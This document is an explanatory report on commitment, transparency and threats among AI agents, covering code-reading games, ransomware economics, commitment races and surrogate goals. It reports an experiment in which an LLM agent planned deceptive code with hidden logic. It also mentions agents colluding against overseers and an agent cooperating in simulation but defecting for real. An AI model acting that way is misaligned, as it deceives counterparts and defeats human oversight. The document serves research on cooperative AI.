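DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional as well. B's program lets the inspectors in only if A's program commits to an agreed split and to leaving the weak point alone. The two countries might agree that a strong B gets 70 and a weak B gets 20. If B is strong, each country is 10 better off than it would be after a war. A weak B gets what it would have got anyway, and it can't pass itself off as strong because the inspectors would see that it is weak.

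DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for such devices, showing that every efficient outcome that gives each side at least its minimum can be an equilibrium. In these equilibria, nothing is wasted because a party hides information that the other side might exploit. As with the earlier theorem, many worse outcomes are also equilibria.

Their theorem uses devices that recognise only specific counterparts, so they also give a sturdier version based on simulation. It leaves a small opening for cheats, because it sometimes cooperates without checking. The most a cheat can gain is

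u × [1 / (1 − ε)² − 1],

where u is the highest payoff in the game. If u is 100 and ε is 0.01, that comes to about 2.

Showing code can also reveal information that an agent wants to keep private. A seller who reads "accept any price up to 100" in a buyer's program can hold out for 100. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping private facts in a separate module, or having copies of the agents inspect each other inside a sealed environment that deletes its contents if a copy tries to leak anything.

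### What language models do with each other's code

Until recently, people wrote all the programs in this research. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models read and write such programs.

The researchers first tested how well models read code. They gave 12 models 239 programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly for 88.0% of the programs when the researchers had removed comments and revealing class names, and for 84.2% when they replaced nearly every name in the code with random characters. Models did worse on programs that involve chance.

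These models are now old, and newer ones should read code better. But the question was also easier than the one a trading partner faces, because a strategy that cooperates with an unconditional cooperator might still exploit other agents, and none of these strategies was written to fool a language model.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner next had agents built on Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, write programs to play against each other. They told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to deceive the opponent where it helped. Each agent wrote ten programs and saw its opponent's previous program before writing the next. The programs could also read each other's current code as they played. The researchers ran every pairing ten times in two games: the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid, in which a player who takes the other's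 coin gains 1 point and the other loses 2.

The deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. All three types generally earned the most against cooperative agents, which lost some points to exploitation, but not many.

The programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first round. After that, the agents mainly responded to what they had seen in earlier rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, they settled on simple variants of tit for tat. Repeated play makes this kind of reciprocity possible without any access to code, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether agents would cooperate in a single deal.

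One agent in the coin game planned a program that would mislead its reader. The agent had noticed that its opponent always followed a simple rule, and it wanted to predict the opponent's next step and exploit it. It planned to include a decoy function that also looked like a simple rule, and to hide the real calculation behind bland names. The finished program left out the decoy but kept the bland names. A careful reader could still have found the calculation, because the program had to contain it to use it.

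Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated how mixed populations of the three types would change over time. In the coin game, the plain score-maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, both an all-cooperative and an all-deceptive population were stable, so the result depended on the starting mix.

In a separate test, two agents built on DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs. The researchers ran the test ten times, with 20 rounds each. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and when both had cooperated in the previous round, they did so again in 305 of 306 cases. These results don't show that the programs overcame the problem of the extra space, because the prompt had also suggested starting cooperatively and falling back on tit for tat if the code was hard to judge. Programs that followed this advice would have cooperated without recognising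 any similarity.

### When agents see only part of each other

Real agents will rarely see each other's full code. A buyer might know only which company built the supplier's model, or how the model answered some test questions. Duclaux and colleagues therefore gave each of their eight programs probabilities for which program it was facing. A program cooperated if it was likely enough to be facing one it would cooperate with. The researchers called the required probability the program's caution.

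Transparency here means the share of uncertainty about the opponent that the information removed, from 0 to 1. Full cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. With caution at 0.8 and information about how programs behave, the only equilibria at a transparency of 0.47 were mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough. Information about code similarity lowered the threshold to 0.07. Programs that demanded certainty cooperated only under full transparency.

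The exact thresholds are specific to these eight programs and this payoff table. Under the other assumption about proof lengths, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold. The figures are useful mainly as evidence that agents may not need full transparency to cooperate. Transparency can also help agents collude against the people or systems that oversee them.

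The kind of information matters as well as the amount. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to the other side but makes a different move, the equilibrium outcomes that don't involve chance are exactly those of the original game. The database job then goes back to no payment and no delivery. A supplier could publish thousands of lines of code and still be in this position if its decision to deliver depended on a line it kept back.

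### From short programs to working agents

The behaviour of an agent built on a language model comes from its weights, which are billions of learned numbers. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that other agents can't make sense of these numbers, and that feeding one network's weights into another would take far too much computing. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld also questions how many programs anyone can prove things about in practice. Simulation requires no proof, but the counterpart needs a working copy of the model, which few companies would hand over.

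Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by having language models write their strategies as ordinary source code, which other language models can read. The method worked in several simple coordination games and in a game of gathering food on a grid.

In the database job, a short program could control the payment and the release of the file while a language model did the cleaning. The buyer's agent could read that program and see that it would release the file on payment, but not whether the file was any good. Showing code can settle who moves first, but the parties would still need another way to ensure the quality of the work.

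DiGiovanni and Clifton name another obstacle to their scheme, which is that an agent may show one program and run a different one. The other side can't see the switch, so it would undo every benefit of transparency. A sealed computer can certify a short program, but the certificate must cover everything that could override the program, including the operator's ability to replace it after the buyer has paid.

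Another weakness of simulation is that it works only if the simulated program behaves as it would in the real deal. DiGiovanni and Clifton's design therefore hides from each program how deep in the chain of simulations it is, because a program that knew could cooperate in every simulation and then defect in the real deal. This is easy to hide from a few lines of code but much harder to hide from a capable agent with internet access, which might notice that the bank isn't responding. Such an agent could deliver the database in every simulation and keep the 80 in the real deal.

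## Threats, ransomware and the race to commit first

A commitment device that makes an agent's promises believable also makes its threats believable. Whether making threats then benefits the agent depends largely on how often the targets refuse.

### When a threat is worth making

In this literature, a threat is a commitment to harm another party unless it meets a demand, even though carrying out the threat would also hurt the party making it. Suppose the supplier's agent again threatens to delete the buyer's customer records, this time unless the buyer pays an extra 30. Deletion would cost the buyer 50, and it would cost the supplier 10 in lost business.

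Without a commitment, the supplier would back down if the buyer refused to pay, because it would lose 10 by going through with the deletion. But if the supplier has visibly handed the deletion to a program that the supplier can't stop, the buyer must either pay 30 or lose 50, so it pays. The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can gain power over another by giving up its own freedom to back down.

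The supplier has to bind itself before it knows how the buyer will respond. If the buyer refuses with probability r, the supplier can expect

30(1 − r) − 10r = 30 − 40r.

This is positive as long as r is below 75%, so the threatener can profit on average even if most targets refuse. The less the threatener loses by carrying out the harm, the higher the refusal rate at which it still profits. If the supplier lost 1 instead of 10 by carrying out the deletion, it would profit at any refusal rate below about 97%.

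The buyer does better to pay even if the deletion is uncertain, as long as it puts the chance above 60%, since 60% of 50 is 30. A program that deletes the records with a probability of 70% is therefore enough to make the buyer pay, and it costs the supplier only 7 on average when the buyer refuses. Schelling discussed threats like this, which leave something to chance.

Schelling also observed that someone who makes a promise has to carry it out if it succeeds, while someone who makes a threat has to carry it out only if it fails. A supplier that promises to clean databases must spend 60 on each one, which limits how many promises it can make. An agent whose targets all obey spends nothing on carrying out its threats, so it could make a great many at once.

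The supplier needs to make a believable promise not to demand more after the buyer pays, as well as a believable threat. If the buyer expects another demand for 30 next week, giving in will cost it 60, and it would rather lose the records.

### The second promise in ransomware

Criminals who use ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files, demand money for the key, but they also have to persuade the victim that they will hand it over. Many gangs now also steal data, or steal it without encrypting anything, and promise to delete their copy if the victim pays.

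In *Ransomware and Reputation* (Cartwright and Cartwright, 2019), a victim pays only if the ransom is less than the value of the files times the chance of getting them back. A victim who values the files at 100 will pay 40 only if they think that chance is above 40%. If the gang is known to return files nine times out of ten, it can charge the same victim up to 90.

Once a ransomware victim pays, the criminal has little reason to keep the promise to return the files, because returning them takes work, such as guiding the victim through decryption. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Ransomware Negotiation* that without a working reputation system, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for the victim to refuse to pay and the criminal to destroy the files. If reputation matters enough to the criminal, the victim pays any ransom below both the value of the files and what it can afford,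 and the criminal returns them.

The threat also needs support. Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright (2019), in *To pay or not*, adapted a model of kidnapping in which the victim answers the demand with an offer. The further the offer falls short, the more likely the criminal is to destroy the files in anger. If the victim offers nothing, that probability is a. Leaving aside the chance of arrest, the largest demand the victim will meet in full is

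D = W × a / (1 + a),

where W is what the victim loses if the files are destroyed. If W is 100, the demand is 50 when a is 1, 33 when a is 0.5 and 20 when a is 0.25. When a is 0, it is nothing. A perfectly calm criminal would accept any positive offer, so the victim has no reason to make a large one. A criminal who credibly refuses to hear any counter-offer can get close to the full 100.

In this model, if keys fail to restore the files 20% of the time, the largest ransom the criminal can demand also falls by 20%. If the criminal would profit more by taking the ransom without restoring the files, victims foresee this and refuse to pay, which makes the attack pointless. The criminal therefore gains from being unable to accept a lower ransom or to keep the money without restoring the files. Cartwright and colleagues note that it is hard to build a reputation for both, because a victim who writes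 online that "my files were destroyed" rarely explains whether they paid in full.

Cartwright and Cartwright worked out when a reputation for returning files is worth protecting. In their model, a criminal attacks a new victim in each period, and victims learn from what happened to earlier ones. If victims treat all gangs alike, no gang can improve its own reputation, so the best policy is never to return files. If instead a single failure to return files ends all payments for good, the criminal usually has reason to return them. In an example of this second case, the values victims place on their files are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and returning files costs 0.01. The criminal then does best to return them unless it cares about the next period less than 2% as much as the present one.

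In a simulation where victims look at how the gang treated the last few people who paid, always returning files earned the gang the most when returning them was cheap and the gang was patient. When returning files cost 0.1 and the gang discounted the future by 10% per period, never returning them usually earned more, because the gang could collect a lot of money before word spread. The exception was when victims looked only at the last two payers, so a bad reputation formed almost at once.

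Other criminals can damage a ransomware gang's reputation for keeping its word by imitating it. Fang, Xu and Zhao (2020), in *Should the Ransomware be Paid?*, found that fake ransomware may be more common than expected because it can be so profitable. AI agents can easily switch identities, which makes honest trade harder and should therefore make ransoms harder to collect too.

### Paying for a promise that nobody can check

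In February 2024, police from several countries took down LockBit, one of the largest ransomware gangs, and discovered that it had kept data that victims had paid it to delete. *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), a report by Coveware, which helps victims respond to attacks, explains that many advisers had recommended paying because LockBit had a strong financial reason to keep its word.

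That reasoning comes from the reputation models, and it failed because they assume that later victims find out who was cheated. A victim learns quickly whether a decryption key works, but nobody outside LockBit could see whether it had deleted stolen data. It could therefore break its promises for years without harming its reputation.

A ransom payment can also secure a promise from one party while another still has the stolen data. In the same month, a gang called ALPHV, or BlackCat, attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the United States. After its parent company, UnitedHealth, paid $22 million, ALPHV shut down. The partner who had carried out the attack said they had never received a share and still had the data. Weeks later, another group, RansomHub, demanded money over the same files.

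Something similar happened in June 2026 after a group called Icarus stole sales records belonging to customers of Klue, a software company. According to Coveware, someone reportedly paid to have the data deleted, but a separate criminal group turned out to have samples of it and the victims' names.

A gang may fail to keep a victim's case secret even if it intends to. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) describes how a leak of one gang's internal chats identified several victims that had paid to keep their cases secret.

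Payment rates have fallen a long way, although each source measures a different group of victims:

- Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. The share of victims who paid fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 28.8% in 2025.
- Among Coveware's own cases, 23% paid in the third quarter of 2025, as SC Media's *Cyber extortion success rate declining* reports. The rate reached a record low in the second quarter of 2026, when only 15% paid in cases of data theft alone. It rose slightly in the third quarter, but victims still resolved nearly 80% of incidents without paying.
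- The security company GuidePoint saw the share fall from 50% to just under 21% in a year, as Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, reports. That is about six payers in 29 cases, so the exact figure means little.

Distrust of criminals is one likely reason fewer ransomware victims pay, and Coveware emphasises it. The company has also credited better work by police, lawyers and security staff. Victims who can restore their systems from backups have less reason to pay.

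Fewer victims are paying ransoms, but attacks have not fallen. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026. Those who do pay often pay more. Chainalysis found that the median payment rose 368% in 2025, to nearly $60,000, so attackers' total revenue hardly changed. In Coveware's data, the median payment rose to $400,000 in the third quarter of 2026, but the average fell 45% because there were fewer very large payments.

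The threat to delete the customer records becomes unprofitable at a refusal rate of 75%, so a rate of about 80% would defeat it. That rate wouldn't deter a gang that can publish stolen files at almost no cost to itself. Refusals would have to approach 100% to remove the gang's profit, unless the attack itself is expensive to mount.

Individual victims also have too little reason to refuse to pay. *"Extortionality" in Ransomware Attacks* uses the term *extortionality* for the harm that one firm's payment does to others by encouraging more attacks. A firm that pays 40 to recover files worth 100 gains 60, while most of the harm from the later attacks it encourages falls on others.

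### Supplying the missing trust

Smart contracts could help criminals, as well as honest traders, make deals with people they don't trust. In *The Ring of Gyges* (2016), Ari Juels, Ahmed Kosba and Elaine Shi gave an early warning about what they called criminal smart contracts, which let anonymous people deal with each other even when both have every reason to cheat. They concluded that such contracts could support several kinds of crime, including the sale of stolen secrets, and called for safeguards.

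In ransomware, such a contract would make payment depend on a working decryption key. Zhang and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal of this kind, which other researchers intended to reduce victims' losses. They also propose an automated negotiation that finds a price without revealing the most the victim would pay or the least the attacker would accept. Both schemes would help victims whose systems are already down, since the interruption often costs more than the ransom.

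Contracts that bind a ransomware gang to return victims' files would also make attacks more profitable. Suppose the amounts victims think their files are worth are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and returning the files costs the gang nothing. If victims believe they have a 50% chance of recovery, the gang does best to charge 25. Half of them pay, and it earns an average of 12.5 per attack. If a contract raises the chance to 100%, the gang does best to charge 50. Half still pay, and they are now sure to get their files back, but the gang earns an average of 25 per attack, twice as much as before.

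Smart contracts would help gangs that encrypt data much more than gangs that steal it, because a program can check that a key opens a file but can't check that no copy of the file exists. The sealed computers that can prove they have deleted something don't solve this problem, because stolen files have already existed outside them. Coveware expects some gangs to go back to simpler attacks with more predictable outcomes because data theft has become an unreliable way to make money. A way to guarantee working keys would give them another reason to make that change.

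Reputation systems can also support both cooperation and extortion. Zhang and colleagues note that an accurate record of which attackers keep their word could be kept on a blockchain or by insurers. A register that lets AI agents prove they have kept past promises would help extortionists too, unless its operator checks what the agents promised.

### What moving first is worth

Threats are one example of how a party can gain by binding itself before the other chooses. Suppose a supplier can do careful or quick work, and a buyer must place a large or small order without knowing which it will get. In each pair of results, the supplier's is listed first.

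| | Large order | Small order |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful work** | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Quick work** | 4, 0 | 2, 1 |

The supplier earns 1 more from quick work than from careful work, whatever the buyer orders. The buyer therefore expects quick work and places a small order, so the supplier gets 2. If the supplier can visibly bind itself to careful work, the buyer places a large order and the supplier gets 3.

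The supplier can do better still by committing to randomize. If it binds itself to do careful work 51% of the time, the buyer still slightly prefers the large order, and the supplier gets 3.49 on average. The buyer's average falls to 0.51, about half what it got when nobody could commit.

Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir proved a general version in *Leadership Games with Convex Strategy Sets* (2010). In a two-player game, a leader who can commit to any mixture of moves does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game without commitment, apart from some complications when the follower is indifferent between its replies. The leader must be able to mix, because a player who commits to "rock" in rock-paper-scissors loses. Most of the paper's conclusions don't hold with three or more players.

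Joshua Letchford, Dmytro Korzhyk and Vincent Conitzer showed in *On the Value of Commitment* (2014) that the advantage of commitment has no upper limit in some games, when measured as the ratio of what a player gets with commitment to what it gets without. In the supplier's game, for example, if a small order brought only 0.02 for quick work and 0.01 for careful work, the supplier would get 0.02 without commitment and 3 with it, or 150 times as much.

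It can also be fragile. In *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995), Kyle Bagwell found that even a slight error in what the follower sees can destroy the advantage. Suppose the buyer receives a report on the supplier's choice that is right 99% of the time:

1. If the buyer is sure that the supplier has chosen careful work, it will dismiss a report of quick work as one of the rare errors and place a large order anyway.
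2. The supplier can then switch to quick work and get 4 instead of 3.
3. The buyer can foresee this, so it can't be sure of careful work after all.

The only equilibrium in which neither side randomises is the original one, with quick work and a small order. But Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens showed in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that another equilibrium, with some randomness, comes close to the leader's best outcome when errors are rare. In the example, the supplier chooses careful work 99% of the time, the buyer places a large order after about half of the bad reports, and the supplier gets about 2.99.

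An agent's power to threaten therefore depends on how well others can see that it has bound itself. This also gives the target a reason not to look. If the supplier can see that the buyer's agent can't receive the message about the deletion program, the supplier has nothing to gain by setting the program up, because it can't influence the buyer's agent.

### When both sides commit

Committing early stops being an advantage if both sides do it. The standard model of this is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The payoffs for two agents with conflicting demands might be as follows.

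| | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A insists** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

If A binds itself to insist and B finds out in time, B yields, because it gets 1 by yielding and 0 by insisting. A then gets 5, so each agent wants to commit before the other does.

Suppose instead that each agent must decide whether to commit before it sees what the other has done. If B commits with probability p, A can expect 3 − 2p from yielding and 5 − 5p from insisting. These are equal when p is 2/3. In the equilibrium that treats both agents alike, each commits with that probability, and they clash in 4 cases out of 9. Each expects a payoff of 1.67, although both would get 3 if neither could commit and both yielded. The game also has equilibria in which one agent always insists and the other always yields, but two strangers have no obvious way to settle which of them insists.

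The agents commit less often when a clash would be worse. If a clash left each agent with −10 instead of 0, each would commit with a probability of 2/13, they would clash about 2% of the time, and each would expect a payoff of about 2.69. The model gives some reason to hope that agents would avoid the worst disasters, provided that they know the stakes and reason correctly about each other.

Trying to commit is riskier when two parties bargain over a price. *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen, 2008) models two parties who can each try to bind themselves to a demand at a small cost. Each attempt succeeds with probability q. In the database job, the two parties would be dividing the joint gain of 40.

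Each side does best to demand nearly the whole gain of 40. If the other side has bound itself to the same demand, even a modest demand would fail, because almost nothing is left. If the other side hasn't, it will accept even a tiny gain. Both therefore try to commit to that demand, and the talks collapse whenever both succeed, which happens with probability q². The results below assume that they split the gain equally when neither succeeds, and ignore the small cost of trying.

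| Chance that an attempt succeeds (q) | Chance of impasse | Average gain for each side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 15 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 10.2 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 3.8 |

In the race to commit first, better commitment devices leave both sides worse off. Ellingsen and Miettinen find three possible outcomes when attempts to commit never fail. In two of them, one side takes everything, and in the third, conflict is very likely.

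The programs that read each other's code don't have this problem, because each makes its move depend on what the other has committed to. Commitments are dangerous when an agent makes them without regard to the other side's commitments, or before it can find out what those are.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that advanced AI systems could be drawn into making binding commitments as early as they can. The argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how a situation arose. Such an agent threatens others whenever it expects them to give in without retaliating, and gives in itself whenever a threat against it is credible. By committing early, it can largely control the behaviour of agents that commit later.

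"Early" here means that an agent commits when it has learned little about the others, whatever the time. An agent that learns of a rival's commitment will adapt to it, so each agent has an incentive to bind itself before it finds out. This incentive remains even though all the agents would benefit from thinking longer and learning more about one another.

In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems, neither intending to be a bully, each bind themselves to punish anyone who makes an unreasonable demand. Their definitions of "unreasonable" differ slightly, so when they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war. The definitions come from two well-known rules for a fair bargain. The Nash solution picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

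The database job shows how these rules can set different prices. Suppose a regulation forbids any price below 80, so the price must lie between 80 and 100. The supplier can then gain at most 40 and the buyer at most 20. The Nash rule sets the price at 80, which gives each side 20. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule sets it at about 86.7, which gives each side two-thirds of its maximum. If the buyer's agent is bound to the Nash rule, it treats any price above 80 as bullying, while a supplier's agent bound to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule won't go below 86.7. The sale fails even though both principals asked only for fairness.

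Serious threats and destructive fights are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo argues that this may not hold for AI, because software can acquire a devastating commitment through a change to its code, whereas people can't summon lifelong resolve at will. In one anecdote, a toddler threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and was lucky that she couldn't commit to it. AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against, and they may care less about their reputation if they don't expect to meet others as powerful as themselves. People, too, make brutal threats where no authority restrains them.

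Kokotajlo describes these as strong claims "weakly held" and is not certain that the problem is a big one. The argument applies only to agents that reason in this narrow way. Present-day agents don't fit that description neatly, since one extra sentence in the prompt made the models in ContractSim keep most of their contracts.

### Can agents avoid the race?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an essay from April 2025, argues that agents don't need to rush to commit. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) An agent only has to commit before it looks at the other side's commitment, and it can put off looking for as long as it likes. This gives it time to think carefully, choose a reasonable demand and commit to it. In the essay's view, an opponent that commits recklessly in the hope of winning gains nothing, because its target will have already bound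 itself by the time it learns of the commitment.

Two careful agents might still demand slightly too much, so the essay proposes making the penalty proportionate. When two agents divide a pie, each commits to demanding a share and to punishing the other in two ways. It destroys whatever the other takes beyond what its own demand leaves over. It then cuts the other's share by another half a percentage point for every point by which its own final share falls short of its demand. If both demand 49%, each gets 49%. If both demand 51%, each ends up with 47%. If both demand d%, where d is above 50, each ends up with (200 − 3d)%, or nothing if that is negative.

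| Share that each side demands | Share that each side ends up with |
|---|---|
| 51% | 47% |
| 55% | 35% |
| 60% | 20% |
| 67% or more | 0% |

Each side therefore loses a few points after a small misjudgement, whereas in chicken both would lose everything. Without the extra punishment, an agent could demand 70% in the hope of meeting someone who had asked for only 30%, and if it was wrong, it would do no worse than if it had made a fair demand. The scheme helps little when agents have very different ideas of a fair share.

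Within days, the essay's author found what might be a fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment to give in to any opponent that bound itself without knowing about the exception. This seems harmless, because an opponent that didn't know about the exception can't have been exploiting it. But if agents reason this way, an agent can again win by blindly binding itself to an extreme demand, and the race to commit first resumes. The author still believes that the scheme would keep small overlaps from turning into disasters.

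A commenter on the essay takes a different approach, arguing that an agent can refuse an unfair demand even when the opponent can no longer back down. The purpose of refusing is to keep opponents from gaining by binding themselves to unfair demands. Such a policy deters an opponent that can predict it, but not one that has already bound itself on the assumption that others will give in.

Agents might also agree to have a third party check their commitments. Leskelä considers a shared arbitrator with far more computing power than any of the agents, which would verify what each intends but not punish anyone. If it published every commitment as soon as an agent made it, two agents would be less likely to bind themselves without knowing of each other's commitments. But they might then compete to be first in its queue. On a blockchain, the operators who order transactions, and who take bribes,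 would decide which agent came first.

Leskelä also suggests that the first highly capable AI systems may be poor at making credible commitments, and that later ones may redesign themselves to be easier for others to read. The risk of a clash may not fall steadily as these abilities develop. Agents that can't bind themselves can't lock in incompatible demands, and agents that can read each other before committing can avoid doing so. An impasse is most likely between two agents that can bind themselves firmly but need time to find out what the other has done.

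## Limiting the damage that threats can do

A principal that expects threats can order its agent to refuse them all, or press for limits on who may use commitment devices. It can also arrange for any threat that is carried out to destroy something the principal doesn't mind losing.

### Refusing every threat

In the earlier example, the supplier demands an extra 30 and threatens to delete the customer records, which would cost the buyer 50 and the supplier 10. If the supplier is certain that the buyer will refuse, it makes no threat, and the buyer keeps its money and records.

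The policy works only if the supplier estimates the chance of refusal at more than 75%, the break-even point. The supplier has some reason to doubt that the buyer will refuse, because once the threat is in place, paying is cheaper for the buyer than refusing. The buyer therefore needs a commitment device of its own, such as a payment program that accepts only invoices both sides approved in advance.

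Refusal also comes too late to deter a supplier that has already bound itself, and the two then lose 60 between them.

Suppose ten suppliers would threaten a buyer that always pays, and paying all ten would cost the buyer 300. If a policy of refusal deters seven of them, the other three cost the buyer 150. If it deters only three, the other seven cost it 350. Refusal here costs less than paying only if it deters more than four of the ten.

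Threateners may also punish agents for adopting such a policy, to discourage others from doing the same. Baumann raises this risk in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) and notes that the punishment would fall on whatever the agent's principal really cares about. Baumann doesn't consider the argument decisive and thinks firm refusal may still be valuable.

### Restricting commitment devices

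The operator of a commitment device could decline to enforce threats. It would have to examine what each commitment does, because a promise and a threat can have the same conditional form. One possible test is whether the commitment could leave the other party worse off than if the two had never dealt with each other. A supplier's commitment to withhold its work until the buyer pays would pass this test, but a commitment to delete the buyer's records if the buyer doesn't pay would fail it.

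Many commitments are harder to identify as threats. Suppose the supplier has maintained the database for years, and the buyer would lose 50 if it stopped. If the supplier commits to stopping unless the buyer pays another 30, the buyer is in the same position as under the deletion threat, but suppliers are normally free to end a service. Baumann also considers it quite difficult to distinguish threats from mutually beneficial trade. Another limit is that an operator can restrict only its own device, so a supplier that it turns away could make the commitment through a program on a public blockchain.

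DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, calls for "differential progress on cooperative commitments". This means developing commitments that help agents cooperate ahead of those that make conflict worse. Harmful commitments include the incompatible demands that agents lock in during a commitment race. Letting agents withdraw these demands after a clash might not solve the problem, because each agent might expect the other to exploit that option by demanding more. The agenda focuses on promoting better commitments and doesn't propose a way to police harmful ones.

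In the database case, the buyer can more simply keep a copy of the records. If restoring them costs 5, the buyer loses less by refusing than by paying 30.

### Giving threats a harmless target

A surrogate goal can help protect things that have no backup. Baumann proposes adding one to an agent so that others threaten something its principal doesn't mind losing. In Baumann's example, Alice is afraid that Bob will threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, all he does is make the sphere.

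The Center on Long-Term Risk, in *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, traces the idea to unpublished 2016 work by Caspar Oesterheld and the name to Baumann's post.

In the database example, the buyer could make its agent care whether the supplier burns 10 units of its own money. Burning the money would cost the supplier as much as deleting the records, but would not harm the buyer. Suppose the agent gives in to either threat 60% of the time. In the first two rows, the supplier's result comes first.

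| | Threat to delete the records | Threat to burn 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer pays** | 30, −30 | 30, −30 |
| **Buyer refuses** | −10, −50 | −10, 0 |
| **Value destroyed by a refused threat** | 60 | 10 |
| **Supplier's average result** | 14 | 14 |
| **Buyer's average result** | −38 | −18 |

The buyer loses 20 less on average. The supplier is no worse off, so it has no reason to punish the buyer for the change.

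This works only if the agent takes both threats about equally seriously. Suppose it reasons that burned money does its principal no harm, and gives in to that threat only 30% of the time. The supplier then averages 2 from threatening to burn money, so it goes back to threatening the records. If the agent gives in 80% of the time, the supplier averages 22, and the buyer has made threats against itself more profitable. When the two responses are equal, the supplier has no reason to prefer either target, so DiGiovanni describes an agent that cares very slightly more about the surrogate goal.

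The new goal also shouldn't affect the agent's other work. The buyer doesn't want its agent to spend money stopping strangers from burning their own money. Baumann suggests basing the goal on something that almost never happens except as a threat, or making the goal apply only when someone is using that thing as a threat.

A threatener might still target both goals at once to raise the stakes. To discourage this, Baumann prefers a surrogate goal with no upper limit, so that Bob could threaten to make a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

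### Would threateners go along with it?

In the example, giving the agent something else to protect doesn't attract more threats, because the supplier averages 14 either way. But this requires that both threats cost the supplier the same to carry out. Deleting a customer's records may bring a lawsuit, while burning its own money probably won't. If the legal risk adds 5 to the cost of deletion, the agent should respond only to a threat to burn 15. These costs also vary between threateners and change over time, so Baumann suggests a surrogate goal that changes with them.

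But surrogate goals don't stop extortion. The buyer in the example still pays 30 in 60% of cases, and extortionists can use the money to become more powerful.

A threatener may also ignore the surrogate goal. The buyer is then no worse off, as long as its agent responds to threats against the records as it did before. But the buyer gains nothing either, so the surrogate goal helps only if the supplier believes it is real. Pretending to have the goal is risky, because a supplier that sees through the pretence will threaten the records.

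Even a real surrogate goal can be hard for others to believe in. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* notes that people judge what an agent values partly by what it does. A buyer's agent that pays for backups and security shows that it cares about its records. But if its surrogate goal works as intended, the agent never spends anything to prevent money from being burned, so others can't see the goal in its behavior. The agent could demonstrate the goal by wasting some money, or its developer could let others inspect its goals. Baumann also recommends announcing the goal before adopting it, because an agent that already has the goal has a reason to keep it secret.

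*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models the problem that threateners may know things about their own costs that their targets don't. Suppose some suppliers can delete the records at a cost of 8 instead of 10. They would rather threaten to delete the records than threaten to burn 10. The buyer could get them to switch by having its agent respond to a threat to burn only 7, but this would raise a typical supplier's average gain from 14 to 15.2. The buyer therefore has to choose between deflecting more threats and making threats less attractive.

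### Improvements that are safe for everyone

Surrogate goals are one case of a more general idea. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, study principals who hand a decision to representatives without knowing how the representatives will make it. A change to the representatives' instructions is a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves no principal worse off, however the original conflict would have gone. Formally, let Π(G) be the outcome the representatives reach in a game G, and let u give each principal's true payoff. A new game S is a safe Pareto improvement on G if, for every principal,

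u(Π(S)) ≥ u(Π(G)) with certainty.

In the main example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or yield it. By default, each commission raises an army, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. If both commissions then demand the desert, the countries go to war.

The two countries can instead tell their commissions to raise no army, to send only a political leader, and to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as a war.

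| | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the commissions must use | True payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| **Only country 1 demands** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only country 2 demands** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Both yield** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. The only change is that a clash no longer causes a war. For example, if each commission makes a demand a quarter of the time, they clash one time in 16, and each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. But the countries don't need to know these odds to see that neither can lose from the change.

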